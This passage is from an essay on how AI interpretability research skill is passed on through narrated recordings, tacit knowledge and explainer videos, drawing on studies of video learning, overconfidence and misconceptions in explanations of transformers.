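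Nanda explains the three modes well without a video, but a recording can also show how long he stays in each one and how much evidence he needs before switching to another.

By September 2025 he was advising newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He offers the recordings as examples of how small such a project can be and how fast to move. If experiments run quickly, he thinks a beginner should aim for a new plot every few minutes and try another approach after two hours of learning nothing. He also says that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. People who have only read papers could easily mistake that stage for failure.

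### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by working beside an expert. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied a case where a lack of it was easy to detect because the apparatus either worked or didn't.

A TEA laser runs on carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. It is hard to pass electricity evenly through the gas at that pressure because it tends to break down in a single arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a working version in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. There was already plenty to read about the laser, including internal reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned by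 visiting or phoning a laboratory that had one, or from people who moved between laboratories.

Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would put it on the bench, which fits the diagram equally well. But the wire from the capacitor would then be too long, its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) would be too high, and the laser wouldn't work.

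A video of the working laser would show the frame, but a viewer might not realise that it mattered. Even the experts often didn't know which details were important. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time considered insignificant. Another laboratory thought its electrodes had to match a set of equations very closely, and couldn't machine them to fit. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

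Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles always contain enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study therefore doesn't prove that thorough instructions would have failed. A later article did include scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but started by phoning the people who wrote it.

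The problem can last much longer than it did with the laser. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists had only just managed to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire from twenty years earlier, and attributes the delay partly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

Copying a result is easier in interpretability and seldom requires a visit, because so much of the apparatus is text. MadHatter could download Nanda's notebook and run the same experiment, including its bug, which no physicist could do with the Canadian laser. But a notebook doesn't record why Nanda made one plot instead of another, or what he noticed in it.

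### Can video stand in for an apprenticeship?

In *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer*, Burja argues that video can partly replace learning a skill in person. Before online video, a learner had to be in the room with a skilled person, so a craft could die out with a master who had too few apprentices. Now anyone can watch a skilled person online. Burja's main example is Julius Yego, a Kenyan javelin thrower who couldn't find a coach and instead studied recordings of the Norwegian champion Andreas Thorkildsen. Yego won gold at the 2015 World Championships.

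Yego's success shows that learning a great deal this way is possible, but not that it is common. He also practised for more than a decade, and had a coach by the time he won. A reader of Burja's essay guessed that very few people who look up javelin videos ever learn to throw a javelin.

Burja hopes that science will benefit too, since a camera may capture knowledge that experimenters don't realize they have. JoVE, a peer-reviewed video journal, has been filming laboratory methods since 2006. But another reader pointed out that the argument works best for skills you can see. A viewer can watch how someone braids hair, but can't see the important part of a mental skill, and a teacher often helps most by noticing a learner's subtle mistakes. The reader suggested filming a session in which a facilitator keeps stopping people to ask what is going on in their heads.

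Researchers who narrate their work show viewers how they think as they go. *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject*, a list that readers have helped extend, gives Nanda's recordings as its first example because they could show what AI research "really looks and feels like". It also includes videos of the Fields medallist Tim Gowers thinking through mathematics problems in real time. The list's compiler believes that such videos have already helped cooking and housekeeping a lot, but isn't sure they will do the same for research.

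### Thinking aloud changes the thinking

In *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?*, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak describes three long sessions he streamed publicly, in which he worked through a disagreement with a book, read a review paper and built a prototype. He found it surprisingly easy to concentrate for more than five hours. But he felt he had to narrate, and he couldn't do that while ruminating, so he had to switch between the two when he got stuck. Explaining a confusion sometimes cleared it up, but other thoughts were too unformed to put into words, and trying to do so could damage them.

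He also felt pressure to get unstuck sooner than usual, by giving up or changing strategy. This worried him because he has often solved a problem by persisting for hours or weeks. And he had a vague sense of performing, which he thought might make him avoid anything difficult or strange. Programming teachers may feel something similar. For the thesis *I Feel Like I'm Teaching in a Gladiator Ring*, Berger (2023) interviewed university instructors, teaching assistants and students about writing code in front of a class.

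Nanda seems to mind much less. He recommends announcing a Zoom call and doing research on it for several hours while people watch, because it makes him productive. He has estimated that narrating makes his normal work take 10–20% longer. The two accounts are compatible because an audience helped both men keep working and Matuschak's complaint is about the times when the best thing to do is sit and be confused. The question Nanda recorded himself working on suited narration well, since a tiny model gives a researcher something new to look at every few minutes. Viewers could wrongly conclude that research always moves that fast.

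So a recording may leave out the slowest thinking for the same reason that a paper does: it is hard to show to anyone.

### Watching raises confidence more than skill

Matuschak also wondered how much viewers were deluding themselves when they told him they had learned from his sessions. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) gives some support to his doubt. Its six experiments, with 2,225 people, tested what happens when someone watches a skill repeatedly without practising it.

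The first experiment used the trick of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. People who watched a five-second video of it a single time rated their own chance of success at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who watched it 20 times gave themselves 3.9. Spending the same extra time reading instructions, or just thinking, made no significant difference.

Three more experiments compared such predictions with performance. In the darts experiment, some people predicted their score and others threw. In the other two, the same people did both.

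| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0–100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (strangers' rating, 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Predictions rose significantly every time, without a significant rise in performance. People judged their moonwalking about right after a single viewing but overestimated it after 20.

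Kardas and O'Brien think viewers learn what the steps are and overlook how it feels to perform them. When they cropped the tablecloth video to hide the performer, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel significantly more skilled. In the last experiment, 145 museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and their average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Writing out a step-by-step explanation of the juggling or reading the pins' weight and dimensions barely changed people's ratings.

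These experiments don't closely resemble watching Nanda. The skills were physical, the clips lasted seconds and showed one flawless performance, and people tried the skill only once, straight afterwards. Kardas and O'Brien say that repeated watching might still help in the long run, and suggest that seeing someone unskilled, or someone working through a learning curve, could affect viewers differently. A recording with the errors left in might therefore make people less overconfident than a polished demonstration would, but the experiments didn't test this.

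Live coding, in which a teacher writes a program in front of the class, resembles a research recording much more than moonwalking does. Students watch the code take shape and, ideally, watch the teacher make and fix mistakes. Both students and teachers tend to believe it helps. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Live Coding in CS1*, Shah, Hogan and colleagues (2023) compared it with showing finished code in a first programming course and concluded that live coding alone may not bring many of the benefits people see in it. According to *Is live coding worth it?*, a summary for teachers, it didn't improve results more than explaining prewritten code, and the only statistically significant differences favored the prewritten code.

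One explanation is that students only watch. So *An Empirical Evaluation of Active Live Coding in CS1* (Shah, Rexin and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of live coding in which students also write code during the demonstration. It didn't improve their learning or how they went about programming.

These results are discouraging, but both groups did learn, and by about the same amount. A good explanation of finished code is itself an effective way to teach. The students were also beginners, whereas most of Nanda's intended viewers can already program and want to get better at choosing experiments, a skill that programming exams don't measure. Still, anyone who claims that watching the process teaches more than a clear account of the result needs to explain these findings.

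### Predicting, running the code and asking questions

Riggs's group paused the video of Nanda's session to predict what would come next, then could check their predictions against what he did. Nanda recommends learning research judgement by making predictions and finding out which were right. But the video only shows what Nanda did. If a viewer would have made a different plot, they can't tell from the recording whether it would have been a better or worse idea.

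A viewer who runs the notebook can make the other plot and see whether it was informative. This is how MadHatter found a bug that Nanda had missed. Running the code, like holding the bowling pins, brings the viewer into contact with the real thing. This also fits the trial in which beginners learned more from *Transformer Explainer* than from 3Blue1Brown's videos. The result on active live coding suggests that typing along isn't enough. But following a teacher's program line by line is different from testing your own idea, and I expect the second to teach more about research.

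People on one of Nanda's live Zoom calls can ask why he did something while he still remembers. Viewers of the recording have to rely on the comments, where Baker got a useful answer. Matuschak points out that an apprentice also gets feedback on their own work, which watching can't provide. This may be the part of an apprenticeship that video is worst at replacing. When Nanda began supervising researchers, he was surprised by how much difference even a weekly check-in made.

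### Recordings from before AI agents

In 2022 Nanda typed most of his code himself, with Copilot completing some of it. By September 2025 he told newcomers that it was a mistake not to make language models a core part of how they code. The researchers he mentored had improved strikingly within six months, and he credited a good share of that to better models. AI agents now write much research code, so parts of the 2022 session show a way of working that is becoming outdated.

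The debugging is probably the most dated part. An agent asked to review the notebook might well have spotted "max" in seconds, and a newcomer who spends hours practising this may be practising the wrong skill. But Baker's complaint about the unexplained Copilot code matters more now. If an agent writes the whole experiment, a useful recording has to include what the researcher asked for, how they checked the code and what made them trust the plot.

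Choosing a question, noticing that a result is odd and deciding when to stop have changed less, and they take up more of a researcher's day once an agent does the typing. A recording from 2026 could therefore show more of the judgement that is hard to write down, if the researcher explains it aloud while the agent works.

### Recordings as training data

Nanda made his recordings for people, but AI systems could learn from them too. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a proposal from early 2023, suggests that AI safety researchers record how they work so that developers can later train AI assistants on the data. The data could include document edit histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary. Nanda's session on word order is its example of spoken commentary.

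A ten-page paper can take years of thought, so a training set made up only of papers contains very little of the process a model is supposed to imitate. OpenAI had already trained a model to play Minecraft using YouTube videos, which was some evidence that models could learn from watching. The proposal also argues that if safety researchers collected data on their research process and other fields didn't, AI might speed up safety work more than it sped up the race to build stronger systems.

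Constant recording is intrusive, colleagues in a meeting would have to consent, and a leak could expose private conversations or dangerous research. The proposal warns against a culture that expects everyone to take part, since that might put people off joining the field.

It also concedes that recordings would matter less if developers relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it imitate people. Developers have since come to rely on it heavily, and Nanda noted in 2025 that the leading models all learn this way to reason at length before they answer. They didn't need thousands of hours of narrated research to start working step by step.

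Recordings could still help where good results are slow to appear or hard to score. A program can check at once whether code runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. So far there is very little recorded material to learn from. By 2023, Nanda had recorded 23 hours, published and unpublished, which is about three working days. Written advice is easier to use, and at least one researcher has already put Nanda's into the standing instructions of a coding agent, but hasn't yet carefully tested whether it helps.

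A model trained on narrated sessions would also inherit their gaps. If Matuschak is right, people on camera give up on hard problems sooner than they should, and an assistant that imitated them might learn to do the same. Recording every keystroke wouldn't fix this, because someone who is thinking hard may not touch the keyboard for an hour.

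## Do polished explanations mislead viewers?

Calling an explainer misleading can mean that it contains a false statement, that viewers mistake an invented example for a research finding, or that they hear a caveat and forget it. Anyone can check the script for false statements, and its writer can correct them. The other two problems are harder to detect because someone has to ask viewers what they understood and remember.

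3Blue1Brown's chapters on attention and stored facts contain few false statements. The most serious error is a demonstration that seemed to fit 10,000 nearly perpendicular vectors into 100 dimensions. In the text of the attention chapter, Sanderson and Sun also correct a number in one diagram. Invented examples are much more common. The two that viewers are most likely to remember, the adjective head and the Michael Jordan neuron, both come with caveats, so whether the chapters mislead people depends mostly on whether those caveats keep viewers from mistaking the examples for real findings.

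### Four beliefs that viewers might take away

A viewer could easily finish the series with four beliefs that are wrong or too simple. Sanderson and Sun's examples encourage these beliefs, even though what they say counts against all four.

| Belief | What Sanderson and Sun say | What encourages the belief anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Each attention head has one readable job | They made up the adjective head, and real heads are much harder to interpret | All their examples of attention are tidy ones |
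| Each fact has its own neuron | Single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature | The only worked example is a neuron for one person |
| Models store facts only in MLP blocks | Facts "seem to be stored" there, according to researchers with partial results | Attention's only part in the example is to bring the two names together |
| Tokens are words | Tokens are often pieces of words | The attention chapter treats every word as one token |

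The attention chapter warns viewers at least four times that real heads are hard to interpret. But after the adjectives, it gives more examples. The words "they crashed the" affect what a reader imagines when "car" comes next. "Wizard" suggests that "Harry" is Harry Potter, while "Queen", "Sussex" and "William" suggest the prince. Sanderson and Sun say the matrices would be different for each kind of update, which makes it sound as if each kind has its own head, and then repeat the warning. Viewers see several clear examples of a head doing one thing but none of a head doing several, which seems to be usual in GPT-2 small.

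The caveat about neurons is blunter. Given the neuron studies from 2026, viewers who remember it word for word may now be too sceptical.

The video gives viewers the least reason to doubt the belief that models look up facts only in MLP blocks. Viewers can easily miss the word "seem," and the chapter doesn't describe any fact that a model looks up in another way. This belief is also the closest to being right. It would be fair to say that many models look up facts mainly in MLP blocks, but attention may do part of the lookup in some.

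### What viewers write down

Viewers' published notes give some idea of what they remember. The notes below are examples, not a representative sample. People who publish notes probably pay more attention than most viewers, and some of them used AI, so if a caveat is missing, the software may have left it out.

*Where Do Facts Go to Live?* is a blog post that closely follows the chapter on stored facts. According to its opening summary, facts "live in the MLP blocks". The body presents this as "the best current answer" and explains how a block could store a fact in principle. The takeaways at the end omit that hedge and describe the blocks as "the factual memory of a Transformer", so anyone who reads only the beginning and the end will miss the uncertainty.

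The post's author also describes the faulty demonstration as a success, presumably because the video has no correction. The post adds detail to the Michael Jordan neuron, whose column could now include six championships and the film *Space Jam*. But the author keeps the caveat that readers can't just look for a Michael Jordan neuron, because the information could be spread over many neurons. According to a note at the top, the author used language models for formatting.

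Another viewer took more faithful notes, describing the example as something a model could do in principle, explaining why real models aren't so clean, and recording the error in the demonstration. But this viewer still treats the location of facts as settled. A third viewer supports the same conclusion by arguing that edits to a model's facts work best in particular MLP layers, an argument that isn't in the chapter. But the experiments on GPT-J showed that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stored the fact.

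Viewers don't always oversimplify. Notes on Sanderson and Sun's transformer overview define tokens as words, parts of words, punctuation or other combinations of characters, even though most of the series' examples use whole words.

Işık's Stanford teaching slides from April 2026, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, also use the Michael Jordan example to explain an MLP block. The first matrix detects three features, "Michael", "Jordan" and "Michael Jordan", and the second adds the information that he plays basketball. Nothing on the slide marks the example as invented. Işık may well have explained that aloud, and the slides soon turn to what happens when a model has more features than neurons. But a student who kept only that slide could mistake it for a diagram of something researchers had found.

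All three sets of notes on this chapter include the caveat about neurons, but they mostly omit the uncertainty about where facts are stored. One likely reason is that Sanderson and Sun give the neuron caveat its own section, where they ask whether the example reflects real models, answer that it probably doesn't, and offer superposition as a reason. Viewers can remember that as an idea more easily than the word "seem", which expresses the uncertainty about facts in a sentence about something else.

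### When the explanation is wrong

Experiments in physics teaching show that viewers can be very bad at noticing when an explanation is false. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two videos about force, each just over two minutes long. Both videos used the same narrator, animations and example of a golf ball coming to rest. In the correct video, the ball stops because friction acts on it. In the misleading one, it stops because it has used up the force stored inside it, a common misconception.

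The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, to one video or the other. Each of the nine test questions had two correct options and two that matched the misconceptions.

| Average score | Misleading video: before | Misleading video: after | Correct video: before | Correct video: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct options | 48% | 50% | 45% | 63% |
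| Options based on misconceptions | 34% | 65% | 33% | 35% |

Both groups learned what their video taught, and they were about equally convinced that the explanation was right and that they had understood it. On a scale where 1 meant full agreement, they averaged 1.66 after the misleading video and 1.71 after the correct one, which was not a significant difference. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconceptions to be more convincing because they fit everyday experience.

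This is an extreme case, because the misleading video was wrong throughout and contained no caveats. It is most relevant to 3Blue1Brown's faulty demonstration, which probably felt as convincing to viewers as a working one would have.

The group that watched the correct video chose more correct options afterwards, but they didn't choose fewer of the options based on misconceptions. They seem to have learned the correct idea while keeping their misconceptions.

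### Saying what is wrong

A video can also state a misconception and explain why it is false. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, tested this with 364 first-year physics students. They randomly assigned each student to one of four presentations on Newton's first two laws:

- a concise lecture
- the same lecture with interesting extra material
- the lecture with common misconceptions stated and refuted
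- a conversation covering the same misconceptions between a student and a tutor

Muller and colleagues found that discussing misconceptions helped students. In a 2023 summary of the paper, the education researcher Chris Mead explains that the result wasn't obvious beforehand, because the discussion might have just given students more to keep track of.

THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) reports that some students who watched Muller's plainer videos said they hadn't needed to pay much attention, because they already knew how a basketball moves through the air. Many of them were wrong, and watching made them more confident in their mistake.

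These students had already seen balls fly through the air, but few beginners come to 3Blue1Brown's series with a theory of attention heads. Beginners are therefore more likely to pick up a wrong idea from the video than to bring one to it. Muller's approach could still help if the video included a warning about the wrong idea that its example might create.

For attention, Muller's approach would mean telling viewers that they might now expect each head to have one job, then showing them a real head with several. Sanderson calls the adjective head "made up", but a viewer could still conclude that real heads have other single jobs. He couldn't have used the best evidence on this point, because it came out after the video. The chapter on stored facts comes closer to Muller's approach, which may be why people mention its caveat about neurons in their notes.

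### Does polish make people overconfident?

In a 2013 study by the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues, students who watched a fluent lecturer expected to remember more than those who watched a halting one deliver the same script, but they didn't remember significantly more. Kardas and O'Brien's experiments on physical skills fit the same pattern.

It is less clear that animation makes the problem worse. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite several studies in which pictures or animations led learners to overestimate how much they understood. But Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, describe an earlier experiment that found no difference between video and text explanations in what people learned or in how well they thought they had understood.

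Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made their misleading physics video in PowerPoint with stick figures, so it wasn't polished either. A clear, confident explanation may be enough to make people feel they understand, however it looks. If so, a well-written blog post about the Michael Jordan neuron could mislead readers as easily as the video does.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also tested a way to bring people's confidence closer to what they know. They showed trainee primary school teachers a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Some then had 30 minutes to apply its ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill and a wind turbine powering a lamp. Before the task, this group rated its understanding at 3.60 out of 5, while a group that only watched the video gave a rating of 3.59. After the task, the first group's rating fell to 3.30.

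The task made people less confident, but it didn't teach them more physics. The two groups scored 49% and 50% on the knowledge test. Ratings matched test scores somewhat better after the task, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.21 in the group that only watched. The task is still useful, because people who know they haven't understood something have a reason to keep learning.

The ratings may have fallen partly because the questions changed. After the video, people rated statements such as "the video was easy to understand". The researchers dropped or reworded some of these statements for the rating after the task, so the two ratings don't measure exactly the same thing.

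Students who scored worst also overestimated themselves most. Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone judged themselves equally well, because some people with ordinary knowledge guess badly on the test and end up in the lowest-scoring group. But if people who know less really do overestimate themselves more, that would be worrying, because 3Blue1Brown's series is for people new to the subject.

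A second study, with 175 people, compared the harder task with one that only asked them to recall the video's content. The two tasks reduced overconfidence about equally in the long term. A few simple questions after a chapter on attention might therefore help reduce viewers' overconfidence, even if they never run a model themselves.

### Experiments on videos about language models

The closest test of these videos is Cho and colleagues' trial of *Transformer Explainer*. The group that watched 3Blue1Brown scored lower on the quiz than the tool's users but rated its understanding about as highly, as an illusion of understanding would produce. However, the researchers designed the quiz to compare teaching materials, so it can't show whether viewers mistook an invented example for a finding.

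No published experiment seems to have asked viewers of 3Blue1Brown or Welch Labs whether they hold any of the four beliefs. Researchers could fairly easily test this by showing some people the attention chapter as it is and others a version without the caveats. A month later, they could ask both groups whether anyone had found the adjective head in a real model. If the groups gave the same answers, the caveats would appear to make little difference.

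Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested animated videos about language models on beginners. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos or none. Each video was under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

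On average, people who had watched a video rated the models' mental capacities about the same as people who hadn't (2.51 and 2.44 out of 7), although the companion video did lead people to attribute more capacities to the models. Viewers overall were more confident in their ratings (4.95 compared with 4.47). That extra confidence is hard to justify, because most of the 40 capacities didn't come up in any of the videos.

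The machine video is the most like 3Blue1Brown's chapters, and its script includes two of the four suspect beliefs. To explain attention, the narrator asks what might follow "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". A person might notice that "favorite" is positive, that "to the" suggests a place and that "summer" narrows down which one. The narrator says attention in a language model works similarly, with many operations "each focusing on a different clue". That is very close to saying each head has one readable job. The narrator also describes the model as choosing among words, without mentioning tokens.

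Chen and colleagues didn't test whether viewers believed any of this. Their second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, tested whether the videos changed how people use a model's answers. Participants answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which sometimes contradicted itself. When it did, participants gave the same answer as Theta 62% of the time on average. Those who had watched the machine video did so 57% of the time, and the drop in agreement from consistent to inconsistent responses was significantly larger in this group.

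An oversimplified account of how a model works made people slightly more careful with its answers, so they benefited without an accurate picture of attention heads. However, none of the videos significantly changed how much people relied on Theta overall.

People can also draw a false conclusion from an entirely accurate lesson. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) describes workshops where people build a tiny language model by hand. The model picks each word from those that followed the previous word in a text such as *The Cat in the Hat*. Participants enjoy the workshops, and the conclusion they most often report is that large language models are "just" probability and randomness, without reasoning or understanding.

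That is a good description of the model they built, but the exercise can't show that it also fits a transformer. A model that looks only at the previous word couldn't plan a rhyme before writing the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The paper is a report by people who run the workshops, not a controlled study, so it doesn't show how common this belief is or how long it lasts. Still, like someone who takes the adjective head for a typical one, the participants seem to have learned how a simple example works and assumed that the real thing is similar.

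### In defence of a simple first explanation

Teachers often start with a simple model and correct it later. This is easier to defend when the later lesson adds to the first instead of replacing it. Someone who thinks a golf ball stores force has to give up that idea to understand Newton's laws. After learning attention from the "fluffy blue creature" example, though, a viewer can keep the queries, keys, values and softmax, and only has to learn that real attention heads are less tidy.

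The defence is weaker for people who never reach the later lesson. Many viewers of the transformer overview apparently don't go on to the attention chapter, and very few are likely to read research papers, so a caveat belongs in the same video as the example, where Sanderson usually puts it. Viewers who do continue will soon see real attention heads, and those who stop probably don't need to know how many functions a head performs.

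Without 3Blue1Brown, most viewers would get a worse explanation or none at all, rather than a careful paper. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' study covers attention in a few sentences and doesn't warn viewers that real attention heads are hard to interpret. Sanderson shows the actual calculation and repeatedly says which parts he invented. It would be unfair to blame him for everything that people leave out of their notes.

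The weaker points are specific and fairly easy to fix. Sanderson could put the correction to the faulty demonstration where viewers will see it. The chapter on stored facts could include a minute on what researchers don't know about where models store them, as it does for neurons. A picture of one messy attention head from a real model would probably help viewers more than another sentence saying that real heads are messy.

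Researchers' own talks can also mislead. When Nanda published the transcript of a talk introducing his field, he wrote that he feels implicit social pressure in such talks to make things look clean, nicely packaged and somewhat optimistic. He asked readers to treat the talk as a "maybe vaguely accurate" snapshot. This warning came with the transcript, so people who only attended the talk may never have seen it.

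He did give them more specific caveats. While explaining induction heads, he said he was describing the simplest form of the circuit and that real models are always messier than researchers would like. He also said researchers use the name "induction head" both for heads that behave in a certain way and for heads that use a particular algorithm, and that these may not be the same heads.

Nanda has a stake in his subject that Sanderson doesn't. His talk was partly meant to get people excited about working on a list of open problems. A researcher knows more about what can go wrong, but also has more reason to show the results that worked. A talk isn't necessarily more balanced than an animation just because the speaker did the research.

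### When AI makes the explainer

AI already makes some of the material people learn from after watching these videos. *Transformer Attention Mechanism Explained* (2026), written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarizes 3Blue1Brown's attention chapter. It correctly explains that a transformer predicts what comes next and that the program first splits the text into tokens. But a summary has to leave things out, and the omissions can easily include caveats.

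AI agents that write code can also produce animations, and Sanderson's animation software is free. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate AI-made videos about transformers are, or compared them with videos that people make. They could be more accurate than most, since the strongest models are very good at mathematics. A model asked to check the script of the chapter on stored facts might well have caught the error in the demonstration.

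Viewers may have treated careful animation as a sign of accuracy. It used to take a lot of work, so it was reasonable to guess that the maker had also taken care over the facts. That sign was never reliable, and it is less reliable when a careless script can easily be given equally good animation. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's two physics videos looked the same, and viewers trusted them equally.

AI could also make it easier to apply the lessons of the experiments. It could write a few questions for each viewer to answer after a chapter, or run a small model and replace an invented attention head with a measured one. Someone would still have to check that the head does what the narrator says, as researchers do with ablations.

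Corrections may be harder to get when an anonymous channel releases hundreds of generated lessons. Yoder could write to Sanderson about the vectors, but a viewer who finds a mistake in one of these lessons may have nobody to tell.
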